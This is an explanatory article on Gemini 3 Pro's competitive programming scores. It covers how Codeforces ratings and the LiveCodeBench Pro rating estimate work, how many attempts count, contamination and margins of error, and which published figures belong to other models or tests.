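# Gemini 3 Pro's competitive programming scores

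## What do contest ratings and coding benchmarks measure?

In competitive programming, entrants write programs to solve algorithmic problems in timed contests. Each problem specifies a task, the input and output formats, and limits on running time and memory. An automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests and accepts it only if it passes all of them. Because nobody has to mark the answers by hand, the problems are convenient for testing language models as well as people.

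Gemini 3 Pro is a large language model from Google that handles text, images, video, audio and code, and can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced its preview release on 18 November 2025, along with Gemini 3 Deep Think, a separate mode for harder reasoning.

At launch, Google reported a rating of 2,439 for the model on LiveCodeBench Pro. Later web pages listed its score as 91.7% on LiveCodeBench, a different benchmark. Understanding either number requires some background on human programming contests, especially those on Codeforces, the website whose rating scale LiveCodeBench Pro uses.

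### A Codeforces round

Codeforces holds a contest, or "round", about once a week. Under the default rules posted by the site's founder, contestants get two hours to solve five problems, all released at the start. During the round, the judge runs each submission on a small set of "pretests" and returns a verdict immediately. The full set of tests runs only after the contest, so a program that passed the pretests can still fail and earn nothing.

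Speed and accuracy both count. The Codeforces user djm03178 gives the scoring formula in a tutorial: in a round of $d$ minutes, a problem worth $x$ points, solved in minute $t$ after $w$ wrong submissions, brings in

$$\max\left(0.3x,\; x - \left\lfloor \frac{120\,x\,t}{250\,d} \right\rfloor - 50w\right).$$

In a two-hour round, a 1,000-point problem solved after 45 minutes with one wrong submission is worth 770 points, after deductions of 180 for time and 50 for the wrong submission. Contestants can also "hack" each other's solutions. Someone who has locked in a solution to a problem may read other people's code for it and propose an input that breaks it. A successful hack gains 100 points, and a failed one loses 50.

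In easier rounds, rank depends on the number of problems solved. Ties go to the contestant with the smaller time penalty, which grows by ten minutes for each wrong submission on a problem the contestant eventually solves.

The site sorts contestants into divisions by rating. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name, lists the usual ranges: Division 4 for ratings up to 1,400, Division 3 up to 1,600, Division 2 up to 1,900 (sometimes 2,100), and Division 1 from 1,900 up. Some rounds combine Divisions 1 and 2 and are open to everyone.

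### How a contestant's rating moves

A Codeforces rating is a version of the Elo rating from chess, stretched to cover thousands of players in one game. It rests on a formula for the chance that contestant $i$ finishes ahead of contestant $j$:

$$P_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

The predictions depend only on the difference between two contestants' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change them. According to *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015), a contestant rated 200 points higher than another finishes ahead about 75% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher does so about 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 2,439 is 39 points above 2,400, where the title of Grandmaster begins, which would correspond to only a 56% chance of finishing ahead of a contestant rated 2,400.

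Before each round, the site calculates each contestant's expected place by adding up the chances that each other contestant will beat them, then adding one. Before a Division 1 round in 2015, for example, "tourist" had a rating of 3,503 and an expected place of about 1.7, while "Petr" had a rating of 3,029 and an expected place of about 10.7. A contestant's rating rises if they place better than expected and falls if they place worse, and it changes more when the difference is larger. This principle dates from the site's first rating system, which MikeMirzayanov had described years earlier.

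The 2015 version takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places, then searches for the rating that would have given that mean as the expected place in that field. It moves the contestant's rating halfway to the result. For example, a contestant who was expected to come 100th and came 25th has a geometric mean of 50. If their rating was 2,100 and a rating of 2,200 would have given an expected place of 50, they gain 50 points. A small final correction to everybody's rating keeps the total from gradually rising.

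A human contestant's rating summarizes how they placed in past rounds. Points from individual problems determine the order of contestants in a round, and the rating update uses only that order.

### Titles, and how rare they are

Codeforces attaches a title to each band of ratings. The upper ones are:

| Title | Rating |
|---|---|
| Master | 2,100–2,299 |
| International Master | 2,300–2,399 |
| Grandmaster | 2,400–2,599 |
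| International Grandmaster | 2,600–2,999 |
| Legendary Grandmaster | 3,000–3,999 |

(At 4,000 the site replaces the title with the contestant's own user name. Two people have got that far, tourist and jiangly.)

In *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles*, 123gjweq2 (2024) counted 89,352 active users in March 2024, defined as people who had entered at least six contests, including at least one in the previous six months. Their median rating was 1,143. A rating of 1,900 was at the 94th percentile, and 2,400, the threshold for Grandmaster, was at the 99.2nd. About 0.8% of active users, or roughly 700 people, were therefore Grandmasters or above.

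Percentiles like these depend heavily on who is counted. Zheng and colleagues place a rating of 1,777 in the top 4.9% of all human contestants, whereas 123gjweq2 puts the cutoff for the top 6% of active contestants at 1,900. A claim that a model "beats 99% of programmers" is hard to interpret without knowing which programmers were counted.

### Problems have ratings too

Codeforces also rates problems on the same scale as contestants. When announcing the feature, MikeMirzayanov explained that a contestant has about a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own during a typical round. The chance rises to 75% for a problem rated 200 points below the contestant and 90% for a problem 400 points below. By the same formula, a contestant rated 2,400 should solve a 2,800 problem about 9% of the time and a 3,000 problem about 3% of the time.

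Problem ratings make it possible to rate a language model that has never entered a contest. Evaluators give the model problems with known ratings, record which ones it solves, and look for the contestant rating that best fits those results. The resulting rating is an estimate that isn't based on contest placements.

Any errors in the problem ratings carry over into the method's results. The ratings reflect how contestants performed under contest conditions, which isn't quite the same as how hard a problem is. In a comment on the announcement, one user argued that a problem rated 2,500 should have been rated near 1,500, and that few people had solved it because few had bothered to read its long statement. Another asked what a rating means for a problem from a five-hour team contest, when the scale describes individuals in two-hour rounds. With hundreds of problems, some of these errors should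 average out, but errors in the same direction would not.

### One attempt or several

A model can write many programs for the same problem, so a score needs a rule for how many of them count. Suppose a model writes ten programs for one problem and three of them pass every test. Its pass@1 on that problem is 30%, the chance that a program picked at random from the ten is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ programs picked this way is correct. The same ten programs give a pass@2 of 53%, a pass@5 of 92% and a pass@10 of 100%, so the score rises with $k$ even though the model is the same.

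Allowing more attempts can raise a rating substantially. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting and estimated its rating at 1,793 with one attempt per problem and 2,334 with ten. On the human scale, that is a rise of three titles, from Expert to International Master. OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal in which the model could run its code. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the terminal accounts for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points. They didn't test the model with a terminal on the whole benchmark, but the conjecture is plausible because a terminal lets a model compile its program, try the sample inputs and compare its answers with those of a slow but reliable solution before submitting.

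Human contestants may resubmit as well, of course. They pay for each wrong submission, and the clock keeps running.

### Contamination

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web, where contest problems are published with their solutions. If a benchmark's problems were in a model's training data, the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out as a contestant would have to. This is called contamination. It can inflate a score and is not detectable from the score alone.

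*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses contamination by recording each problem's contest date, so that a model can be tested fairly, using only problems from after its training data ends. The dates also make contamination visible. The pass@1 of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base coding model fell from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to about 0% on those from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's results also fell on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff.

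The later problems may have been harder, but probably not by enough to explain the drops in DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's results. GPT-4-Turbo, the Claude 3 models and Gemini Pro showed no comparable drop over the same months. DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's results fell mainly on LeetCode problems, while results on AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly level.

Zheng and colleagues collect problems while the contests are still running, before any solution or discussion is online. They object that, under the earlier approach, a model with web access could still look up the answer to a "new" problem during the test. Both benchmarks have to keep adding problems, because a problem from April 2025 that is new to a model whose training data ended earlier may be in its successor's training data.

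### Two benchmarks with nearly the same name

LiveCodeBench Pro is a separate project from LiveCodeBench, by a largely different group of researchers, with different problems and a different unit of measurement. The figures below describe each benchmark as of its paper, and both have been open to new problems since.

| | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Jain and colleagues, 2024 | Zheng and colleagues, June 2025 |
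| Problems | 511, from May 2023 to May 2024 | 584, up to 25 April 2025 |
| Sources | AtCoder (267), LeetCode (235), Codeforces (9) | Codeforces, the collegiate contest ICPC, the school olympiad IOI and similar contests; no LeetCode |
| "Easy" Codeforces problems | 800 | up to 2,000 |
| "Medium" Codeforces problems | above 800, up to 1,000 | above 2,000, up to 3,000 |
| "Hard" Codeforces problems | above 1,000, up to 1,300 | above 3,000 |
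| Main score | percentage solved (pass@1) | Elo-style estimated rating |

LiveCodeBench and LiveCodeBench Pro use "hard" for very different levels of difficulty. A problem rated 1,300 on Codeforces is at the top of LiveCodeBench's hard bracket but would count as easy in LiveCodeBench Pro. By the Codeforces formula, a human Grandmaster rated 2,400 should solve such a problem 99.8% of the time.

Jain and colleagues deliberately limited the difficulty of their problems, because GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of 392 at the time and a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score close to zero. They took AtCoder problems only from its beginner contests, and Codeforces problems only from Divisions 3 and 4. But as models improve, their scores cluster near 100% and the benchmark stops distinguishing between them. Zheng and colleagues chose to include harder problems, and none of the models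 in their main results solved any problem in the hard tier with one attempt.

The tests differ as well. LeetCode doesn't publish its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate test inputs, and their benchmark has about 17 tests per problem on average. Zheng and colleagues object that weak tests let wrong programs through. For Codeforces problems they rely on the site's own tests, which include the inputs from successful hacks. They also left LeetCode out altogether, on the grounds that its problems are easier and especially prone to contamination. (Jain and colleagues' own results support the second point.)

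Converting a percentage on one benchmark into a rating on the other requires the ratings of the problems behind it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems on "two pointers", a technique for scanning a list from two positions, but only 37% of those on segment trees, a data structure for answering questions about ranges. Its estimated rating was still higher on segment trees (2,495) than on two pointers (1,923), because the segment-tree problems had an average rating of 2,629 and the two-pointer problems 1,777. Of LiveCodeBench's original 511 problems, 502 come from sites that don't use the Codeforces scale.

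## How was the 2,439 rating obtained, and what did it show?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the rating in a table that set Gemini 3 Pro beside its predecessor and two rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the figures for LiveCodeBench Pro:

| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,439 | 2,243 | 1,775 | 1,418 |

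(The same four numbers appear in a launch-day transcription by Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*.)

The order is very different on SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix reported faults in real software projects. In the same table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads with 77.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 76.3% and Gemini 3 Pro with 76.2%, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 trails Gemini 3 Pro by about a thousand points on contest problems.

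### What Google disclosed about the test

Several rows of the launch table list conditions such as "No tools", "With code execution" or "Single attempt", but the LiveCodeBench Pro row notes only that a higher rating is better. The table doesn't specify who ran the test, which contests it covered, whether the model could run its code, or how many attempts counted. Neither does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short document on the model's training, uses and limits. In both places, Google refers readers to a separate methodology page.

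Those details could change a rating by more than the gap between the models. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, allowing o4-mini ten attempts instead of one raised its estimated rating by 541 points, nearly three times Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.1.

At least some of the figures in Google's row seem to come from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Codesota, a website that tracks benchmark scores, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,769 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1,412. Each is six points below Google's figure, which suggests a single source whose ratings shifted slightly between two readings. Codesota also lists GPT-5 at 2,176, and the same number appears as an example in ooai-llm's *Source code for ooai_llm.benchmarks.livecodebench_pro*, the documentation of an independent software library that reads the leaderboard's data.

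According to that documentation, developers can upload their own models' answers to the leaderboard's website for judging. Google could have generated and submitted Gemini 3 Pro's answers, or the benchmark's team could have tested the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which explains how Meta tested a 2026 model of its own, takes a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro from the leaderboard and calls it "self-reported". That is some evidence that Google submitted Gemini 3 Pro's answers, though it concerns the later model.

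As for attempts and tools, Zheng and colleagues give every model the same short prompt, ask for one program in C++ and allow no tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gives pass@1 as the default for all its Gemini scores. One attempt without tools is therefore the most natural reading of the 2,439, but it remains an inference from neighboring documents. (The Deep Think document also describes a Codeforces test that Google ran itself, on 222 problems from April to October 2025. That is a different test from LiveCodeBench Pro.)

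The contests were probably from 2025. Meta describes the problems from April to June 2025 as the most recent set with complete hidden tests. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025, so if the rating is based on that set, the model is unlikely to have learned the solutions in its main training.

### From solved problems to a rating

Zheng and colleagues treat a model as a contestant with an unknown rating $r$. For a problem rated $d_i$, they take the chance that the model solves it to be

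$$\pi_i(r) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d_i - r)/400}}$$

Codeforces uses this curve for people. Each problem in the data has a rating and a result $y_i$, which is 1 if the judge accepted the model's program and 0 if it didn't.

The method also needs a prior, an assumption about the rating before any results are in. Zheng and colleagues use a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Combining it with the results gives the log-posterior, a measure of how well each possible rating fits:

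$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{\text{solved}} \ln \pi_i(r) + \sum_{\text{failed}} \ln\bigl(1-\pi_i(r)\bigr) - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)^{2}$$

The first sum runs over the problems the model solved and the second over those it failed. Together they are higher for ratings that make the observed results more likely. The last term penalizes ratings far from $\mu_0$. The model's estimated rating, $\hat r$, is the value of $r$ that maximizes $\mathcal{L}$.

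At that maximum the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ is zero, which after rearranging means that

$$\sum_i y_i = \sum_i \pi_i(\hat r) + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{\hat r - \mu_0}{\sigma_0^2}$$

Without the prior, the second term on the right disappears, and the estimate is the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number.

Suppose a model attempts ten problems, five rated 2,000 and five rated 2,800, and solves five of them. A contestant rated 2,400 has a 91% chance of solving each of the easier problems and a 9% chance of solving each of the harder ones. That contestant would be expected to solve five problems, so the model's estimated rating is 2,400. If the model solved six, the estimate would be about 2,590.

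Gemini 3 Pro would have received the same rating whichever five problems it solved. When two models face the same problems, the formula gives them equal ratings for equal numbers of solves, even if one solved the five easiest and the other the five hardest. Zheng and colleagues write that their method favors a model that solves fewer but harder problems over one that solves many easy ones, even at the same pass rate, but this is true only if the models faced different problems. We therefore can't tell from the 2,439 rating whether Gemini 3 Pro solved a few very hard problems and missed some easy ones, or did the reverse.

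Without the prior, a model that solved every problem would have an infinite rating. The prior has little influence when the problem set is large and the results are mixed, unless $\sigma_0$ is very small. Zheng and colleagues don't give the values of $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ in their description of the method.

The 2,439 rating comes from applying the formula to the Codeforces part of the benchmark, where every problem has an official rating. The calculation doesn't include the ICPC and IOI problems or the time a model takes.

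### What the four ratings predict

Putting the launch ratings into the formula gives each model's expected chance of solving a problem at four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Rating | Problem rated 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,439 | 99% | 93% | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,243 | 98% | 80% | 29% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,775 | 73% | 21% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,418 | 26% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

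These are predictions from a curve with one adjustable number per model, and real results needn't follow it closely.

A given rating difference multiplies the odds of solving a problem by the same factor, whatever the problem's difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro's 196-point lead over GPT-5.1 multiplies the odds by $10^{196/400}$, or about 3.1. The gap in success rates is widest on problems rated roughly 2,100 to 2,600, where Gemini 3 Pro would often solve a problem that GPT-5.1 missed. Both models should nearly always solve problems rated 1,600 and nearly always fail on those rated 3,000. Gemini 3 Pro's 664-point gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplies the odds by about 46.

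### The margin of error

Google printed the four ratings without error bars. The paper's method does supply a standard error, which measures how far the estimate might be off through luck in the results. It comes from the curvature of $\mathcal{L}$ at its peak: a sharp peak means that only a narrow range of ratings fits the data. Zheng and colleagues compute the curvature numerically. Written out, it gives

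$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \left[\left(\frac{\ln 10}{400}\right)^{2} \sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i) + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\right]^{-1/2}$$

Each problem contributes through $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, which is greatest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of solving the problem. It falls to about 0.07 at a 93% chance and 0.04 at a 4% chance, because a result that was nearly certain in advance adds little information.

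Estimating the standard error for Gemini 3 Pro requires assuming some inputs. If we assume 150 problems with an average $\pi(1-\pi)$ of 0.12 and ignore the prior, the sum is 18 and the standard error is about 41 points. Neither input comes from Google, but 150 is close to the number of problems used for the benchmark's main results. The nonzero pass rates in those results are all multiples of 1/71, which suggests 71 easy problems and 71 medium ones, plus an unknown number of hard ones.

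With a standard error of 41, Gemini 3 Pro's 95% range would be about 2,359 to 2,519. The model is 39 points above the Grandmaster threshold of 2,400, which is less than one standard error. Its 196-point lead over GPT-5.1 is more secure. If both ratings have the same standard error and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 58 points, and the lead is 3.4 times that. But with only 50 problems, the lead would be about two standard errors, which is borderline.

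All of this accounts for luck on a given set of problems, but not for errors in the problem ratings or for the choice of contests. The choice of contests appears to have a large effect.

### Two ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In their June 2025 paper, Zheng and colleagues rated Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,992. Five months later, Google's table listed it at 1,775. The 217-point difference is larger than Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.1.

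The two figures may describe different versions of the model. The paper's figure is for an experimental release from March 2025, while Google's table lists only "Gemini 2.5 Pro". The problems may have changed too, since the benchmark keeps adding new ones.

The paper's results also give some reason to think that Gemini 2.5 Pro's original rating of 1,992 was too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70.4% of the 71 easy problems and 25.4% of the 71 medium ones, which is 50 and 18, or 68 in total. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 77.5% and 16.9%, which is 55 and 12, or 67 in total. Neither solved a hard problem. With totals this close on the same problems, the formula should put the two models about ten points apart, but o3-mini was rated 1,777, 215 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rating in line with Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rates would have been a little under 1,800, close to Google's later figure.

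The paper's breakdown by contest type raises the same doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings range from 1,402 in Division 1 rounds to 1,838 in Educational rounds (practice-oriented contests built around standard techniques), all below its overall rating of 1,992. Each of the other nine models has an overall rating within its own range.

This doesn't prove a mistake, because Zheng and colleagues may have computed the ratings on more problems than the pass rates. They may also have used a somewhat different method, since they describe the ratings in a caption as coming from "head-to-head comparisons with human participants", but the formula in their appendix uses only problem ratings. Either way, the 1,992 is a poor baseline for measuring Gemini 3 Pro's progress. The 1,775 is better, because Google reported it alongside the 2,439 and it is within six points of Codesota's figure.

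### Lower ratings on newer contests

A model's rating can vary widely depending on which contests are used. Zheng and colleagues tracked o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high through recent contests, and all three models' ratings fell sharply. o4-mini-high's rating fell from a peak above 2,300 to around 1,900. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell nearly 600 points within a few rounds, to around 1,400. They note that human contestants' ratings seldom fall that far.

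They suggest two causes. One is that problem writers have begun to choose tasks that language models do badly on, so that contestants gain less by using models to cheat. This would lower a model's estimated rating even if the problems were no harder for people, because the problem ratings reflect only how human contestants did. The other is that contest styles change over time anyway, and the changes happened to put models at a disadvantage.

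Contamination could produce a similar pattern, but it would be a surprising explanation for a shared drop because the three models' training data ended at quite different times (September 2023, May 2024 and January 2025). Chance may account for part of the swings. A single contest has few problems, and eight problems would give a standard error of nearly 180 points under the assumptions used above. But chance alone wouldn't usually make three models drop together.

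A model's rating also depends on the mix of contest types. The formula adjusts for difficulty, so a model should get about the same rating from any kind of round, but o4-mini-high's rating was 2,235 on Educational rounds and 1,840 on rounds that combine Divisions 1 and 2. Zheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to the kind of thinking involved, because the easier divisions and Educational rounds contain more standard techniques, while the others require more original observations.

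Codesota's later figures fit the downward trend. It lists the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 at 1,161, compared with 1,442 in the paper, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,288, compared with 1,334. Changes in version or settings could explain some of the differences.

So ratings from different dates don't compare well, even on the same benchmark. The four ratings in the launch table are more comparable if the models faced the same contests, which seems likely if Google took the ratings from one leaderboard. A shift in contest style would then affect all the models, though not necessarily by the same amount.

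### How long the lead lasted

By February 2026, OpenAI had nearly caught up. The table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* still lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2,439, with GPT-5.2 at 2,393 on its highest reasoning setting. A 46-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a problem by only 1.3 and is smaller than the 58-point standard error of a difference estimated above, so the two models were practically tied. Google's successor model was well ahead of both at 2,887.

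The table has no LiveCodeBench Pro ratings for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, so we can't tell from Google's figures whether Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead of every rival at that point.

Comparisons became harder during 2026 because developers who used the benchmark's problems scored them in different ways. Meta reports pass@1 on the problems from April to June 2025, averaged over four attempts per problem, which gives a percentage instead of a rating. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the technical report on a small open model from Nvidia, estimates Elo-style ratings from the rank the model would have reached among human contestants in 40 Codeforces rounds from January to July 2025. The model gets up to eight submissions per problem, with an allowance for penalties. Its ratings and Gemini 3 Pro's have little in common beyond the scale and the source of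 the problems.

The trackers are also incomplete. Codesota ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Gemini 3 Pro second, but it omits GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It last updated its entries for the two Gemini models in May 2026. LLM Stats, another tracker, ranks only three models, and its link to the LiveCodeBench Pro paper leads to the LiveCodeBench paper instead.

The benchmark's own leaderboard is the best place to check a rating. According to ooai-llm, the leaderboard's data include each model's overall rating, rating history by contest, pass rates for the three difficulty tiers and verdicts on individual problems. For any model with a full set of verdicts, an outsider could use them and the Codeforces problem ratings to recompute the estimated rating and calculate its standard error, which was missing from the launch table.

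As of December 2026, Google's tables for the Gemini 4 models do not include LiveCodeBench Pro. For coding, Google DeepMind instead reports results on benchmarks such as SWE-sweep, FrontierCode and newer versions of Terminal-Bench.

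## Where do the figures 2887 and 91.7% come from?

Both figures are real test results, but only the 91.7% is for Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model in the series, on LiveCodeBench Pro. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, measured 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro on the older and easier LiveCodeBench. A web article later credited both figures to Gemini 3 Pro.

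### 2,887 is the successor's rating

The 2,887 is Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, from the table Google DeepMind published with that model on 19 February 2026. The next column lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2,439, the same figure as at its launch, so the 2,887 can't be the result of retesting the older model. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported both numbers in its coverage of the release.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series, based on Gemini 3 Pro. But their ratings are 448 points apart, a difference that multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 13. If a problem is rated 2,800, the rating formula gives a model rated 2,439 an 11% chance of solving it and a model rated 2,887 a 62% chance.

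LLM Stats attributes the 2,887 to the right model and marks it as self-reported. But it links the wrong paper and mistakenly lists LiveCodeBench's problem sources (LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces).

### 91.7% is Artificial Analysis' score

The 91.7% comes from Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark Leaderboard*, where "Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high)" ranks first ("high" is the reasoning setting). Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model, is second with 90.8%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale is third with 89.6%. Google's February table doesn't include LiveCodeBench.

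Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3 Pro before its public release. In *Gemini 3 Pro* (18 November 2025), the company reported that Google had given it early access and that the model led LiveCodeBench and four of the nine other tests in the company's index.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model writes Python programs for LiveCodeBench and is scored by pass@1. The company uses the LiveCodeBench team's question prompts but leaves out their system prompts, the general instructions that come before a question. The methodology lists the number of questions and repeats for the company's current tests, but not for LiveCodeBench.

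The margin of error is therefore unknown. If there were 300 questions, for example, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Flash would be about three questions.

Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026 and has since retired it from active reporting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, attributed the change to saturation, since the leading models' scores had bunched near the top. The top three models on the leaderboard all date from November or December 2025, so Gemini 3 Pro's first place doesn't show how it compares with newer models.

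Vals AI, another testing company, kept running LiveCodeBench longer. As of 1 September 2026, it ranked Gemini 3 Pro 23rd with 86.41%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was sixth with 88.48%. Vals AI has now stopped testing new models on the benchmark too, again because of saturation.

In its table, 32 other models are within two percentage points of Gemini 3 Pro. One of them, GPT-5.1, is 0.08 points ahead, though it was 196 rating points behind on LiveCodeBench Pro.

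Higher scores than 91.7% also exist. LLM Stats lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, a later model, at 93.5%.

### Why the LiveCodeBench percentages differ

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a third percentage for Gemini 3 Pro, 90.7%, on problems from August 2024 to April 2025. This is close to Artificial Analysis' figure, while Vals AI's is about five points lower than both.

Vals AI's lower score probably comes from a difference in the tests, such as the choice of problems, the prompt or the limit on answer length, rather than from bad luck with one model. Gemini 3 Flash drops by almost the same amount, from 90.8% at Artificial Analysis to 85.59% at Vals AI.

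The version number of the benchmark doesn't settle which problems a model faced. Vals AI describes version 6 as more than 1,000 problems going back to May 2023. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also reports a "v6" score, but only for problems from August 2024 to May 2025. On that selection, Nvidia's small open model solved 87.2%, which is higher than Vals AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro. It would be a mistake to conclude that the small model is better, since the two scores come from different tests. (The paper's main results compare the model with three other open models, and Gemini 3 Pro isn't one of them.)

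Some tables mix scores from different evaluators without warning. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of coding models, has a "V6" column with 91.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 90.8 for Gemini 3 Flash and 83.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. The Gemini scores match those from Artificial Analysis, and the DeepSeek score matches DeepSeek's own, so the column probably combines results from two tests. The "V6" heading is therefore weak evidence of which version Artificial Analysis used.

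Gemini 3 Pro may also have seen some of the problems in training, which is known as contamination. Six of the nine months in DeepSeek's selection fall within the period its training data covers, and Vals AI's problems go back much further. Filtering by contest date only partly solves this, because a selection shared by many models can't start after every model's training data ends.

### The article that joined the two figures

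Codesota's *Gemini 3 Pro Dominates LiveCodeBench at 91.7%* credits Gemini 3 Pro with both the 91.7% and a "Codeforces Pro Elo rating" of 2,887. The percentage is right, but the 2,887 belongs to a different model. Google's table lists it as a LiveCodeBench Pro rating, and the model didn't earn it in Codeforces contests. Someone may have read the wrong column of the table.

The article's chronology is also wrong. Codesota dates the launch of Gemini 3 Pro to 12 March 2026, almost four months late, and calls DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale the previous leader. Gemini 3 Pro came out first, and DeepSeek compared Speciale with it in the December 2025 paper that introduced Speciale.

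Codesota then emphasizes a 173-point lead over Speciale, whose "Codeforces Elo" it lists as 2,714, and equates that lead with winning 73% of head-to-head matchups. The arithmetic is correct, but the 2,887 rating belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two ratings also probably come from different tests, since Codesota lists GPT-5 at 2,493 in the "Codeforces Elo" column but at 2,176 in its LiveCodeBench Pro ranking. *DeepSeek-V3.2* rates both models on Codeforces problems and gives Gemini 3 Pro 2,708 and Speciale 2,701, a seven-point lead that corresponds to winning about 51% of matchups.

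Other numbers in the article have no visible source. It gives Gemini 3 Pro 94.2% on dynamic programming (building a solution from the answers to smaller subproblems), 92.8% on graph problems and 89.1% on combinatorics. Artificial Analysis and Google each report a single score without a breakdown by topic. Codesota also describes a new "algorithmic reasoning pipeline", which it attributes to Google without a reference.

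The article says the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Speciale grows to more than four percentage points on "Div. 1 Codeforces-style problems within LiveCodeBench". That is hard to reconcile with the original LiveCodeBench, which had only nine Codeforces problems, none of them from Division 1.

Codesota's database is more reliable than its article. Codesota's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, the site's page for the model, lists the 91.7% and no 2,887. (It does class the score as coming from the "vendor", which would be Google.)

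### Other Codeforces ratings for Gemini 3 Pro

The same model has several different ratings, even when each is attributed correctly. One comes from Google's own test on 222 Codeforces problems, whose results it published in February 2026. Google DeepMind allowed one attempt per problem and included only problems rated above 1,500 on clist.by, a website that tracks programming contests and calculates its own difficulty ratings.

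The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* lists the ratings from this test:

| Model | Codeforces rating in Google's test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3,455 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2,512 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,352 |

Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the announcement of the upgraded mode, confirms the 3,455 but doesn't mention the 2,512. There is still good reason to trust The Decoder's number. Its table also lists Gemini 3 Pro at 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test, and both scores match Google's figures. The table has no Codeforces score for GPT-5.2, which fits Google DeepMind's explanation that it couldn't get one because of repeated connection timeouts.

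Deep Think's score of 3,455 shouldn't be treated as a Gemini 3 Pro score. Deep Think spends more computation on each answer, and a week after its upgrade, Google DeepMind described Gemini 3.1 Pro as the "core intelligence" behind the upgrade. The 943-point gap between 3,455 and Gemini 3 Pro's 2,512 therefore probably reflects both a better underlying model and longer thinking.

The 2,512 is 73 points higher than the 2,439 from LiveCodeBench Pro, but chance alone could explain the gap. Under the same assumptions as before, a test with 222 problems has a standard error of about 34 points. Combined with the estimated standard error of 41 points for the 2,439, this gives a standard error of about 53 points for the difference.

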